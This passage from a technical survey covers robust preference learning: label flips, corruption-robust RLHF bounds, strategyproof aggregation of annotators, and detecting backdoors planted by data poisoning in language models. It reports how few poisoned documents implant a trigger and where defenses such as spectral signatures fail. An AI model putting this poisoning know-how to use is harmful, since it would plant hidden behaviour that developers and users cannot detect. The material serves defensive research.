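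A developer who knows what drives the errors can do better. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) predict a separate flip probability for each pair from features such as answer length, and use it in the formula for $q$. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with 40% content-dependent flips. Their method, FA-DPO, ordered 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65.0% for DPO and 66.6% for the best competing method. The test favoured FA-DPO, which fits a logistic function of length, because the labels were flipped according to a logistic function of length, perplexity (how improbable the model finds the text) and reward margin. Real annotators' errors may depend on things that nobody has thought to measure.

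The opposite mistake is to discount a correct label. Luo and colleagues show that a single label gives little evidence of whether it has flipped. If a flip is as likely as not beforehand, even someone who knows the true rewards exactly will misjudge whether the label has flipped with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the true difference in reward. For a pair with a true preference of 0.90, that is 10%. Identifying every flip among 20,000 comparisons would require differences of around $\log 20{,}000\approx 10$, far larger than those in ordinary preference data.

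When Luo and colleagues simulated flips only on clear-cut pairs, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. In the language-model runs, it flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. At a 10% flip rate, those were roughly 600 flipped labels and 2,000 correct ones. The damage was limited because these runs only reduced the weights of flagged labels and never reversed the labels themselves.

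The discounted labels may also be concentrated on harmful requests, where they matter most. Fujisawa and colleagues deleted the comparisons in HH that Hölder-DPO had marked as wrong, and every method they tried then produced better answers according to GPT-4. Plain DPO on the cleaned data even beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. Among the deleted examples, they found many harmful requests that a model should refuse. Both answers to these requests supplied information, and the rankings were inconsistent. Those labels may be unreliable, but deleting them also removes training data on harmful requests, and an average win rate might not reflect the loss. Sending the flagged comparisons to a second annotator with clearer instructions costs more but keeps them in the dataset.

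## Learning from preference data when some contributors tamper or exaggerate

Wrong labels chosen to change a model can do more damage than the same number of careless mistakes. They may come from an attacker with access to the dataset, or from an ordinary annotator who exaggerates a real preference to make it count for more. Researchers use robust statistics to deal with attackers, and have turned to mechanism design for annotators who exaggerate. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people gain nothing by lying.

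### When an attacker can rewrite a share of the comparisons

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) applies the strong contamination model to $N$ comparisons between trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The attacker sees the data first and may then reverse the label, rewrite the trajectories, or do both in up to $\epsilon N$ comparisons. Each trajectory has a known feature vector $\phi$, and its reward is assumed to be linear, $\theta\cdot\phi$, with $\theta$ unknown. The way actions change the state must also be linear in the features.

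Rewriting the items gives an attacker more power than flipping labels. Under the logistic loss, a label's pull on its margin never exceeds 1. In a linear reward model, however, its pull on $\theta$ is also multiplied by the difference between the two feature vectors, which the attacker can make very large. The algorithm therefore screens the features before it looks at the labels:

1. Split the data at random into three parts.
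2. Use the first part to make a robust estimate of how the feature differences vary, and rescale the second part so that they vary about equally in every direction.
3. Filter the rescaled differences, removing points that stretch the data along some direction.
4. Fit $\theta$ by trimmed maximum likelihood. Keep the share $1-\epsilon$ of comparisons whose labels the current model finds most probable, refit the model to those, and repeat until the fit stops improving.
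5. Train a policy on the third part with the fitted reward, using a reinforcement learning method that itself tolerates corrupted data.

How well this works depends on data coverage, the range of behavior that the comparisons provide information about. If only 1% of comparisons involve medical advice, an attacker who can alter 1% of the dataset can rewrite all of them, and nothing in the other 99% will contradict the result. The strongest guarantee therefore assumes uniform coverage, which means that the feature differences must vary by at least $5\epsilon$, in suitable units, in every direction. This is demanding because the data must then be informative even about behavior that no sensible policy would show.

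A weaker assumption is that the data cover the directions that matter for one good target policy. The fitted reward can then be far off in other directions, so Mandal and colleagues keep every $\theta$ that explains the data nearly as well as the fitted one and look for the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them. This steers the policy away from behavior whose reward is uncertain.

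The theorems bound how much reward the learned policy loses relative to the target policy. With plenty of data and every other factor set to 1, the bounds are:

| Data coverage | Loss grows like | 1% altered | 0.01% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction | $\epsilon\, e^{\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}}$ | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| Target policy, with an extra condition | $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ | 0.10 | 0.01 |
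| Target policy only | $\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 0.10 |

If the loss were proportional to $\epsilon$, it would be 0.01 at 1% contamination, and halving the contamination would halve it. To halve the loss under a square-root rate, contamination must fall to a quarter of its level, and under a fourth-root rate, to a sixteenth. The rate in the top row is called nearly linear, which is accurate for very small $\epsilon$. At 1% contamination it is barely better than the square root, and above about 1.8% it is worse.

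The fourth root comes from a computational difficulty. To find the least favorable reward, the algorithm needs the slope of the best achievable value as a function of $\theta$, but the robust learning method it uses returns only the value, with an error of about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Estimating the slope from two values a distance $\mu$ apart gives an error of about $\sqrt{\epsilon}/\mu$ from the inexact values, plus about $\mu$ from the spacing. Setting $\mu=\epsilon^{1/4}$ balances the two and leaves an error of about $\epsilon^{1/4}$. Mandal and colleagues reach the square root with a method that also returns the policy's average features, which give the slope directly.

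Some loss from contamination is unavoidable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* for reinforcement learning from rewards rather than comparisons. For every algorithm, there is an environment where, with probability at least one quarter, contamination reduces the total reward by at least $\epsilon/2$ of its largest possible value, even with infinite data. The attacker does this by making two environments that call for different policies look alike.

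The table shows only how the loss scales, so its entries are not predictions. The full bounds also grow with the length of the trajectories and usually with the number of features. Under uniform coverage, they include a factor of $e^{2L}$, where $L$ is the largest length a feature vector can have. This factor is about 7 for $L=1$ and about 22,000 for $L=5$, where the bound is probably too loose to guarantee anything for any realistic $\epsilon$.

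### Several agents, and the distance from language models

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to $n$ agents that affect one another, each with its own reward and labels. The goal is now a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The error is the sum of what each agent could still gain this way.

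With uniform coverage, the bound is again nearly linear in $\epsilon$. If the data cover only an equilibrium and one-agent departures from it, the bound grows like $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Nika and colleagues avoid the fourth root by approximating the slope with a robust mean of the feature differences already in the data. Both bounds are also multiplied by the number of agents, $n$, because the error is a sum over agents. For example, if ten agents could each gain 0.1, the total error is 1. Computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, so they also give a faster algorithm for a weaker kind of equilibrium, with the same dependence on $\epsilon$. It is still unknown whether any method can improve on the square root without uniform coverage.

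All these guarantees for preference data assume linear rewards, and neither team tested its algorithms on a language model. Mandal and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in a grid world, and Nika and colleagues left implementation to future work. The methods in the previous section were tested on language models but have no comparable guarantee against an attacker.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) come closer to practice in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* by using three public preference datasets (Stanford Human Preferences, HH and UltraFeedback). However, they trained log-linear policies, apart from preliminary runs with small nonlinear ones. Their attacker can flip up to $K$ labels but cannot change the answers.

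The method relies on the fact that, in DPO with log-linear policies, flipping a label changes the gradient by the same amount whatever probability $p$ the model assigns to that label. The original label contributes a gradient proportional to $1-p$ in one direction, and the flipped label contributes one proportional to $p$ in the other, so the total change is exactly $\beta$ times the feature difference. The developer can therefore compute this potential damage before training. Trim-K removes the $K$ comparisons with the largest potential damage, without trying to identify which labels the attacker flipped. Soft-Trim-K reduces their weight instead.

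An attacker who only flips labels cannot influence which comparisons Trim-K removes, but can influence the weights in RW-DPO, because they come from a model trained on the corrupted labels. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) takes a precaution similar to Trim-K's when labels arrive one at a time. The learner fixes each comparison's weight before the true label exists, and only then does the attacker see the label and decide whether to flip it.

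Trimming can itself distort the gradient. Suppose that in a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, 100 have a potential damage of 1 and the rest 0.2. An attacker with 100 flips can move the average gradient of plain DPO by at most 0.01. Trimming the 100 high-damage comparisons reduces that maximum to 0.002, but they are also informative, and removing them may move the gradient by up to 0.012 even if nobody attacked. The explicit bound that Yang and colleagues prove for Trim-K is never lower than the corresponding bound for plain DPO. Trimming helps when the model would have learned much the same from the removed comparisons as from the rest, which the developer cannot check without clean labels. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it helped most when the attacker concentrated flips on the high-damage pairs.

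### When annotators exaggerate

Suppose five annotators want a model's level of caution set to 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and each prefers a setting closer to their own. The mean and median are both 0.5. If the last annotator reports 10 instead of 0.8, the mean rises to 2.34 but the median stays at 0.5.

The annotator who raised the mean to 2.34 wanted it to be 0.8, and could have achieved exactly that by reporting 2.3. With the median, this annotator can't do better than reporting honestly, because any report above 0.5 leaves the median unchanged and a lower one can only move it further from 0.8. The same argument works for the other four annotators. A rule is strategyproof if honesty is at least as good as any lie for every participant, whatever the others report.

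*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem with reward models. Each of $k$ annotators has a linear reward $\theta_i$ and labels $n$ comparisons, but may label them as if they had a different reward. The developer wants to maximize welfare, the average of the annotators' true rewards.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two annotators and two possible answers. The first annotator values only the first feature and the second values only the second. Answer A has features $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and answer B has $(\tfrac34,0)$. With honest labels, the average reward is 0.5 for A and 0.375 for B, so the developer chooses A. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature, the averages become 0.25 for A and 0.375 for B, and the developer chooses B. The first annotator's true reward rises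 from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to zero. They also prove that under an existing method that averages fitted rewards, a single strategic annotator can, in the worst case, destroy almost all the welfare by feigning a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

Their alternative, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows:

1. Fit a separate $\theta_i$ to each annotator's labels by maximum likelihood.
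2. Around each estimate, draw a region that contains the annotator's reported reward with high probability.
3. Take one point from each region and compute their median, coordinate by coordinate. Do this for every possible choice of points, and collect the results.
4. Score each policy by its worst expected reward over that collection, and return the policy with the highest score.

The method is approximately strategyproof. With high probability, annotator $i$ gains at most a constant times $\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$ by lying, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per annotator, and $\kappa_i$ is larger when the annotator's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Some incentive to lie remains because estimation errors can change which annotator is in the middle. With 20 features and 2,000 comparisons per annotator, $\sqrt{d/n}$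 is 0.1, and halving it requires four times as many comparisons per annotator.

Learning from preference data that may have been tampered with needs broader coverage than most offline learning, where the data only has to cover the best policy. A dishonest contributor could push training toward any policy, so the data must constrain all of them.

### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with $k$ annotators can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare. This limit is 20% for five annotators and 1% for a hundred, however much data they supply. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. The first kind of rule does badly when everyone else disagrees with that voter,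 and the second does badly when both options are worthless.

Pessimistic Median of MLEs avoids this limit because it is only approximately strategyproof and assumes that policies can set each feature's average independently of the others. Under that assumption, the method can use the median on each feature separately. The guarantee doesn't cover linked features, but real features are often linked (a more detailed answer is usually longer).

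If everyone is honest, the welfare loss is at most about $\sqrt{d/k}+k\sqrt{d/n}$, again ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage. More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second. With $d=20$ features and $k=100$ annotators, bringing the second term down to 0.1 would take $n=20$ million comparisons per annotator. The method may do much better than this worst-case bound, but the paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test this.

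The first term also shrinks only if the median and mean of the annotators' rewards converge as the group grows, and they may not if opinions are skewed.

### When pooled labels already limit exaggeration

Ordinary preference training pools everyone's labels and fits a single reward model. Exaggeration has less effect there, because a label can only be for or against an answer. Suppose the five numbers from the caution example are instead the annotators' reward differences between two answers. The annotator whose difference is 0.8 picks the first answer 69% of the time when honest, and almost always when pretending the difference is 10. This exaggeration raises the share of all labels favoring that answer from 62% to 68%, and the fitted difference from 0.50 to 0.77. Averaging five separately fitted rewards would have raised the difference to 2.34.

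Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give a general result. Write $\alpha$ for the feature difference between two answers to a query, $q$ for the share of labels favoring the first, and $p$ for the probability that the fitted model gives it. At the minimum of the logistic loss, the gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-q)\,\alpha]=0.$$

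If preferences are linear, the model's choices affect an annotator's expected reward only through $\mathbb{E}[p\,\alpha]$, which by this equation equals $\mathbb{E}[q\,\alpha]$. Each annotator's expected reward is therefore the same as if the model answered each query by drawing an annotator at random and copying that person's choice. In such a lottery, an annotator's choice matters only when they are drawn, so they do best by choosing their true favorite.

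Annotators still have some incentive to lie if their honest choices are inconsistent. The person with a difference of 0.8, for example, would gain by always picking the first answer. If annotators always choose the answer they prefer, they cannot exaggerate any further, and ordinary training is strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues also bound the gap when labels are noisier.

The theorem assumes that the training comparisons have the same distribution as the queries the model receives in use, and that the model chooses each answer with the fitted probability. It doesn't cover a model trained to always give the higher-scoring answer, where a few exaggerated labels could decide the answer when scores are close. It also doesn't prevent anyone from gaining influence by opening extra accounts.

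### Sincere minorities

The most serious objection to medians and trimming is that they can ignore honest reports. Suppose 90 of 100 annotators gain 1 unit from a certain kind of answer, and the other ten report losing 20. If the reports are honest, the answer has an average value of −1.1 and the model should avoid it. If the ten are campaigners whose real loss is 1, the average is +0.8 and the model should give it. The reported data are identical in both cases and their median is +1, so a developer who relies on the median will harm the ten people if they are sincere.

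Trimmed maximum likelihood has the same weakness. With $\epsilon$ set to 10%, it may well discard the minority's labels, because a reward model fitted to the majority assigns them the lowest probability.

Pooled training gives the minority some say, since the random draw picks one of them 10% of the time, but it also doesn't account for how much they stand to lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that rules which draw a random person and follow their choice can lose any share of the best achievable welfare, however large. The worst case resembles this example, with a small group that cares intensely and a large majority that mildly prefers the opposite.

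One reply is that such cases may be uncommon. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted linear preferences to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, then calculated the outcome under each aggregation rule. The random-draw rule lost only a limited fraction of the best welfare in all four datasets. But these averages don't show how individuals fared. Some of the 2,387 annotators of language-model answers did worse than if the model had chosen by coin flip. This happened under the random-draw rule, under ordinary pooled training and under the rule that maximized total welfare.

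A developer can also protect people directly by maximizing average welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen floor. This amounts to giving extra weight to those who otherwise would. In the same dataset, this removed the harm beyond the floor, but average welfare fell further as the floor rose. Most of that loss came from a small number of annotators. This method also relies on what people say they want, so it may reward those who falsely claim to be harmed.

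Payments could discourage such claims. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that give annotators an incentive to answer truthfully, even when there is no correct answer to check against. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. A developer who cannot use them needs evidence from outside the labels, and could get it by asking the ten annotators what the harm is and checking whether it is real.

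## Looking for planted backdoors as statistical outliers

A backdoor is a behavior that an attacker plants through training data and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The guarantees in the previous section limit how much reward a policy loses on average, so they do little to constrain its behavior on rare inputs.

### Why a low average error does not rule out a backdoor

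Suppose a model fails on a share $e$ of all inputs, and the trigger appears in a share $q$ of them. If the failure rate on inputs with the trigger is $e_T$, those inputs alone contribute $q\,e_T$ to the average. So $q\,e_T\le e$, which gives

$$e_T\le \frac{e}{q}.$$

If the average error and the trigger's frequency are both one in a million, this bound is 1, and the model may fail every time it sees the trigger. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% on those inputs, the average error must be at most one in a hundred million.

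Guarantees against corrupted data fall far short of that. If the loss grows as the square root of the contamination fraction, with all constants equal to 1, contamination of one in a million still permits an average loss of 0.001. With that average loss, a model could fail every time it sees a trigger that appears in fewer than one input in a thousand. The strongest guarantee in the previous section assumes that the data vary enough in every direction, but a trigger found only in the poisoned examples breaks that assumption.

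Ordinary testing has the same weakness, since ten thousand random test prompts have about a 1% chance of including a trigger that appears once in a million inputs. $q$ describes ordinary traffic, but someone who knows the trigger can put it in every request they send.

### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much contamination a backdoor needs. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, designed to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50. One hundred documents were too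 few, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest.

These figures undermine defenses whose tolerance is stated as a percentage of the data. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share, such as 0.1%. If all documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's dataset would hold 155 million, and 0.1% would be about 155,000, some 600 times as many as the attack needed. A tolerance of 0.1% therefore allows more poisoned documents as the dataset grows. Whether a defense works depends on how many poisoned documents remain after filtering, and the safe number for this attack is somewhere below 250. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents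 would discard about 1.5 million of them in an attempt to remove 250 poisoned ones.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples required. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

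The number of samples needed depends on what the attacker wants. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that a simple backdoor worked every time after about 900 training samples, while a more complex hidden behavior needed a training file of about 60,000. Some backdoors also don't survive later training. Souly and colleagues found that 100 corrective examples cut the success rate of the GPT-3.5 backdoor to below 30%. Those examples dealt directly with answering in the wrong language, so the result is more encouraging for behaviors that safety training already targets than for ones nobody has thought of. Researchers don't yet know how well backdoors from pretraining survive the full post-training of a large model.

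### Backdoors planted through preference labels

An attacker can also plant a backdoor through preference comparisons, by favoring the bad answer only when the prompt contains the trigger. *SAFER* (2025) cites work by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO. In a dataset the size of HH, that would be about 850 comparisons. Souly and colleagues note that earlier studies of post-training attacks did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so it is unclear whether a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough here too.

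PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark for attacks on preference training, showed that a small increase in the poisoned share of the data can change a model's outputs disproportionately, according to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025). Poisoned models also often responded to variations of the trigger that were not in the training data, so searching for one exact phrase could miss much of the problem.

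The robust losses described earlier probably offer little protection against backdoors. They reduce the influence of labels that contradict the model's predictions, such as random flips, which the model can't predict from the text. But poisoned labels are perfectly predictable from the trigger. Once the model has learned the connection, it predicts them confidently, so they look like some of the most reliable labels in the dataset.

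*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found this effect in supervised fine-tuning on three tasks. After two epochs of training, the researchers ranked examples by their loss, treating a high loss as suspicious. They scored the ranking by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random poisoned example has a higher loss than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.029 on one task and 0.000 on the other two, so the poisoned examples almost always had a lower loss than the clean ones. Reversing the ranking would have caught nearly all of them, but a developer would have to know in advance whether high or low loss indicates poisoning.

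Filtering by perplexity, measured with the small model GPT-2, had the same problem. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of clean inputs, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned ones on a knowledge test, which is worse than flagging inputs at random.

### Spectral signatures

The classic statistical defense looks at activations instead of losses. It comes from image classification, where Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, adapted the filtering idea from high-dimensional robust statistics. Their reasoning was that a network trained on poisoned data learns to amplify the trigger, because the trigger predicts the label so well. Poisoned and clean images may then separate in the activations even if they don't in the raw pixels. The method works as follows:

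1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. For each class label, collect the activations of all its examples at one of the later layers and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction in which these vectors vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected.
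6. Train a new network on what remains.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Adding 250 poisoned images to one class made the network misclassify about 90% of test images that contained the trigger. The method often removed every poisoned image, and the retrained network then misclassified triggered images about as rarely as a network trained on clean data.

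Their theorem also shows why rare poison is harder to find. If both groups have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in every direction, the method can separate them when the distance $\Delta$ between their means satisfies

$$\Delta^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\epsilon}.$$

The poisoned group adds roughly $\epsilon\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line between the means, and detection requires this to be large compared with $\sigma^2$. At 5% contamination, the required distance is about $11\sigma$. At 0.00016%, the contamination rate for the largest model in Souly and colleagues, it is about $1{,}900\sigma$. Although the condition is sufficient rather than necessary and the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, the growth of the required distance with $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ is a real obstacle.

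### SPECTRE and the need for a robust covariance

Clean activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which can hide the poisoned examples. Suppose the clean activations have a standard deviation of 10 in direction A and 1 in direction B, and that 2.5% of the examples are poisoned and shifted by 8 units in direction B. The shift raises the variance in B from 1 to about 2.6, still far below the variance of 100 in A. The spectral signatures method scores examples along the direction of highest variance, so it will use direction A, where the poisoned examples look ordinary.

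Whitening solves this by rescaling the data so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction. The variance becomes 1 in A and 2.6 in B, so B now stands out. But the developer doesn't know which examples are clean. Whitening with the ordinary covariance of the whole dataset sets both variances to exactly 1 and erases the signal, as *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) demonstrates. The covariance estimate must therefore be robust to the poisoned examples.

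Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, built a defense around such an estimate. After training a network and identifying the class under attack, it does the following:

1. Project the activations onto the $k$ directions in which they vary most.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples with a robust filter.
3. Whiten all the data with these estimates.
4. Score each example by its squared length, giving extra weight to directions that still have unusually high variance.
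5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, again 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned ones, and retrain.

The first step is needed because robust covariance estimation requires on the order of $d^2/\epsilon^2$ examples in $d$ dimensions. With $d = 4{,}096$ activations and $\epsilon = 2.5\%$ contamination, that is about 27 billion examples, but each CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000. Even 50 dimensions would require 4 million, so the theorem doesn't cover these experiments. No single $k$ worked for every attack, so SPECTRE tries many values and chooses one automatically.

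The table shows how often the simplest attack that Hayase and colleagues tested succeeded after each defense.

| Poisoned images | No defense | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the spectral signatures method removed clean images and left the poisoned ones in place, which made the problem worse. SPECTRE removed 124 of the 125. It removed none without whitening and 51 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance instead of a robust estimate, so the robust estimate accounts for much of the gain.

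Both methods need access to the training data, an upper limit on the amount of poison, and class labels that divide the data into fairly uniform groups. Above all, they need the poisoned examples to differ clearly from the clean ones.

### When poisoned examples do not stand apart

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that detecting poisoned examples is ill-defined without some assumption about the data or the attack. Outlier tests assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in the activations, and attackers who knew this later designed attacks that reduced the separation. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), 100 of 800 images were poisoned. The spectral signatures method was allowed to flag 135 images, and for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned ones. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), SPECTRE found the poisoned examples in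 some datasets but could not separate them in others.

These tests can also fail when too much of the data is poisoned. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 test with 10% of the data poisoned, which contaminated half of one class. Spectral signatures had an AUROC of 0.545, barely better than guessing. Activation clustering, which sorts the activations into two groups and treats the smaller as suspect, flagged nothing. The paper does not explain why spectral signatures failed. It may be because the mean of two equal groups lies halfway between them, so the squared distance from it is about the same for both.

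### Filtering the training data of language models

Data for fine-tuning a language model usually have no class labels, so an outlier test has to compare very different examples with one another. Recent results from such tests are mostly poor.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested spectral signatures on models that summarize code. For Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, 1% of the data was poisoned with three kinds of attack. After filtering, more than 99.9% of the remaining data was clean, which means the filter had removed at least 90% of the poison. Yet after retraining, the three backdoors still worked in 12.5%, 50% and 100% of cases, even with settings chosen using knowledge of the attack. One would expect this if a backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned examples and the filter leaves that many behind.

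The best settings also depend on how much of the data is poisoned. On two older code models with 1% poisoning, the attack succeeded 10.8% of the time on average when the test used ten or more directions, and 97.8% when it used fewer. At 5% and 10% poisoning, fewer directions worked slightly better. Le and colleagues removed 10% or 15% of the data in these experiments, so at 1% poisoning at least nine in ten of the removed examples were clean.

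*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) studied a harder case with no trigger, in which the attacker replaces secure code with vulnerable code that does the same job. On three small models with 5% poisoning, spectral signatures found between 8% and 28% of the poisoned examples. The test also flagged 10% of a dataset that contained no poison. An ordinary security scanner, which looks for known flaws in the code, found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples, with 80 false alarms. A developer who knows what kind of harm to expect may do better by checking for it directly than by looking for outliers.

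Other anomaly detectors did no better in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), where the attacker tried to extract private data. The dataset contained 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 benign ones. When set to flag 2% of the data, most versions of the detectors found none of the poisoned examples.

### Watching the model in use

A developer who cannot clean the data can try to recognize the backdoor when someone uses it. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tested this on five language models with backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback. For one model, they looked for the directions in which activations varied most across 626 ordinary prompts and a smaller set containing the trigger. The two groups separated clearly when there were 313 triggered prompts, but not when there were only ten (1.6% of the total).

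Their own method finds the directions without any triggered prompts, by comparing the model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from. It records the range of activations during normal use along each of the directions in which the weights changed most, and flags any input whose activation falls outside that range. If inputs arrive in random order, the $n$-th is a new maximum or minimum along a given direction with probability at most $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$, which falls as more inputs arrive.

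On the five models, this method caught 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts with a false-alarm rate below 2%. A simpler test, based on how far the activations had moved from those of the original model, caught 11.5% to 97.4% at a 2% false-alarm rate. The weight-based method needs the original model, which outsiders may not have. It also records normal use as a minimum and a maximum, which have the lowest possible breakdown point, so a single triggered input can widen the range. In another backdoored model, the method flagged only 67% of triggered conversations, probably because words from the trigger were common in the traffic used to set the range.

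*SpecGuard* (2026) instead measures the agreement between the suspect model and a small clean model that drafts text for it. Agreement drops sharply when a backdoor activates. On four backdoors, the method detected 95% of triggered queries while flagging 3.3% to 9.7% of normal ones.

Auditing whole models also produces false alarms. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit that flagged one or two of 48 clean models in each of three runs. Three of the four false alarms came from a single model that had learned from harmless data to use the word "record" in nearly every answer on one task. Without information about the training tasks, the audit could not distinguish this habit from a planted one.

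False alarms matter most when triggers are rare. If one query in a million contains the trigger, a monitor with a 3.3% false-alarm rate raises about 33,000 false alarms for each real trigger, too many for people to review. An automatic response is more practical. For example, Zhong and Raghunathan's method can remove the flagged direction from the activations and let the model continue, so a false alarm doesn't have to block the user.

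## Turning noisy and extreme rewards into training updates

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. An error in one reward therefore changes what the model learns from all of them.

GRPO samples $G$ answers to a prompt, often 8 or 16, and gives each a reward $r_i$. The answer's advantage is

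$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO saves that cost by using the group mean, which has the lowest possible breakdown point.

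### One faulty reward among eight

Suppose eight answers receive rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and a faulty 10. The mean is 1.69 and the standard deviation is 3.15. The answer with the faulty reward gets an advantage of +2.64. The other seven get advantages between −0.47 and −0.28, so training makes all of them less likely and barely distinguishes between them. Without the faulty reward, their advantages would have ranged from −1.5 to +1.5.

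Centering on the median, 0.55, restores the correct signs. But the faulty reward still raises the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the median to 3.35, and dividing by that distance leaves the sound answers with advantages between −0.10 and +0.07. Dividing instead by the median absolute deviation, 0.2, separates the sound answers well but gives the faulty one an advantage of 47.

*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens in general. As one reward in a group of $G$ answers grows without limit, its GRPO advantage approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$, every other answer's approaches $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$, and the differences among the other answers vanish. For a group of eight, the limits are 2.65 and −0.38. Choosing a better center cannot prevent this, because all the answers share one divisor.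 If the divisor stays bounded as the error grows, the faulty advantage grows without limit, and a divisor that grows fast enough to stop that shrinks the sound advantages to zero.

Their remedy is to limit each answer's distance $u$ from a robust center before computing the spread:

$$\chi_\kappa(u)=\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}}.$$

This is close to $u$ when $u$ is much smaller than $\kappa$, and it never exceeds $\kappa$. The advantage is the limited distance divided by the root mean square of all the limited distances, with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The table uses $\kappa=1$ and the median as the center.

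| Center and spread | Worst sound answer | Best sound answer | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, standard deviation | −0.47 | −0.28 | +2.64 |
| Median, root-mean-square distance | −0.10 | +0.07 | +2.82 |
| Median, median absolute deviation | −1.75 | +1.25 | +47.25 |
| Median, limited distances | −0.83 | +0.61 | +2.50 |

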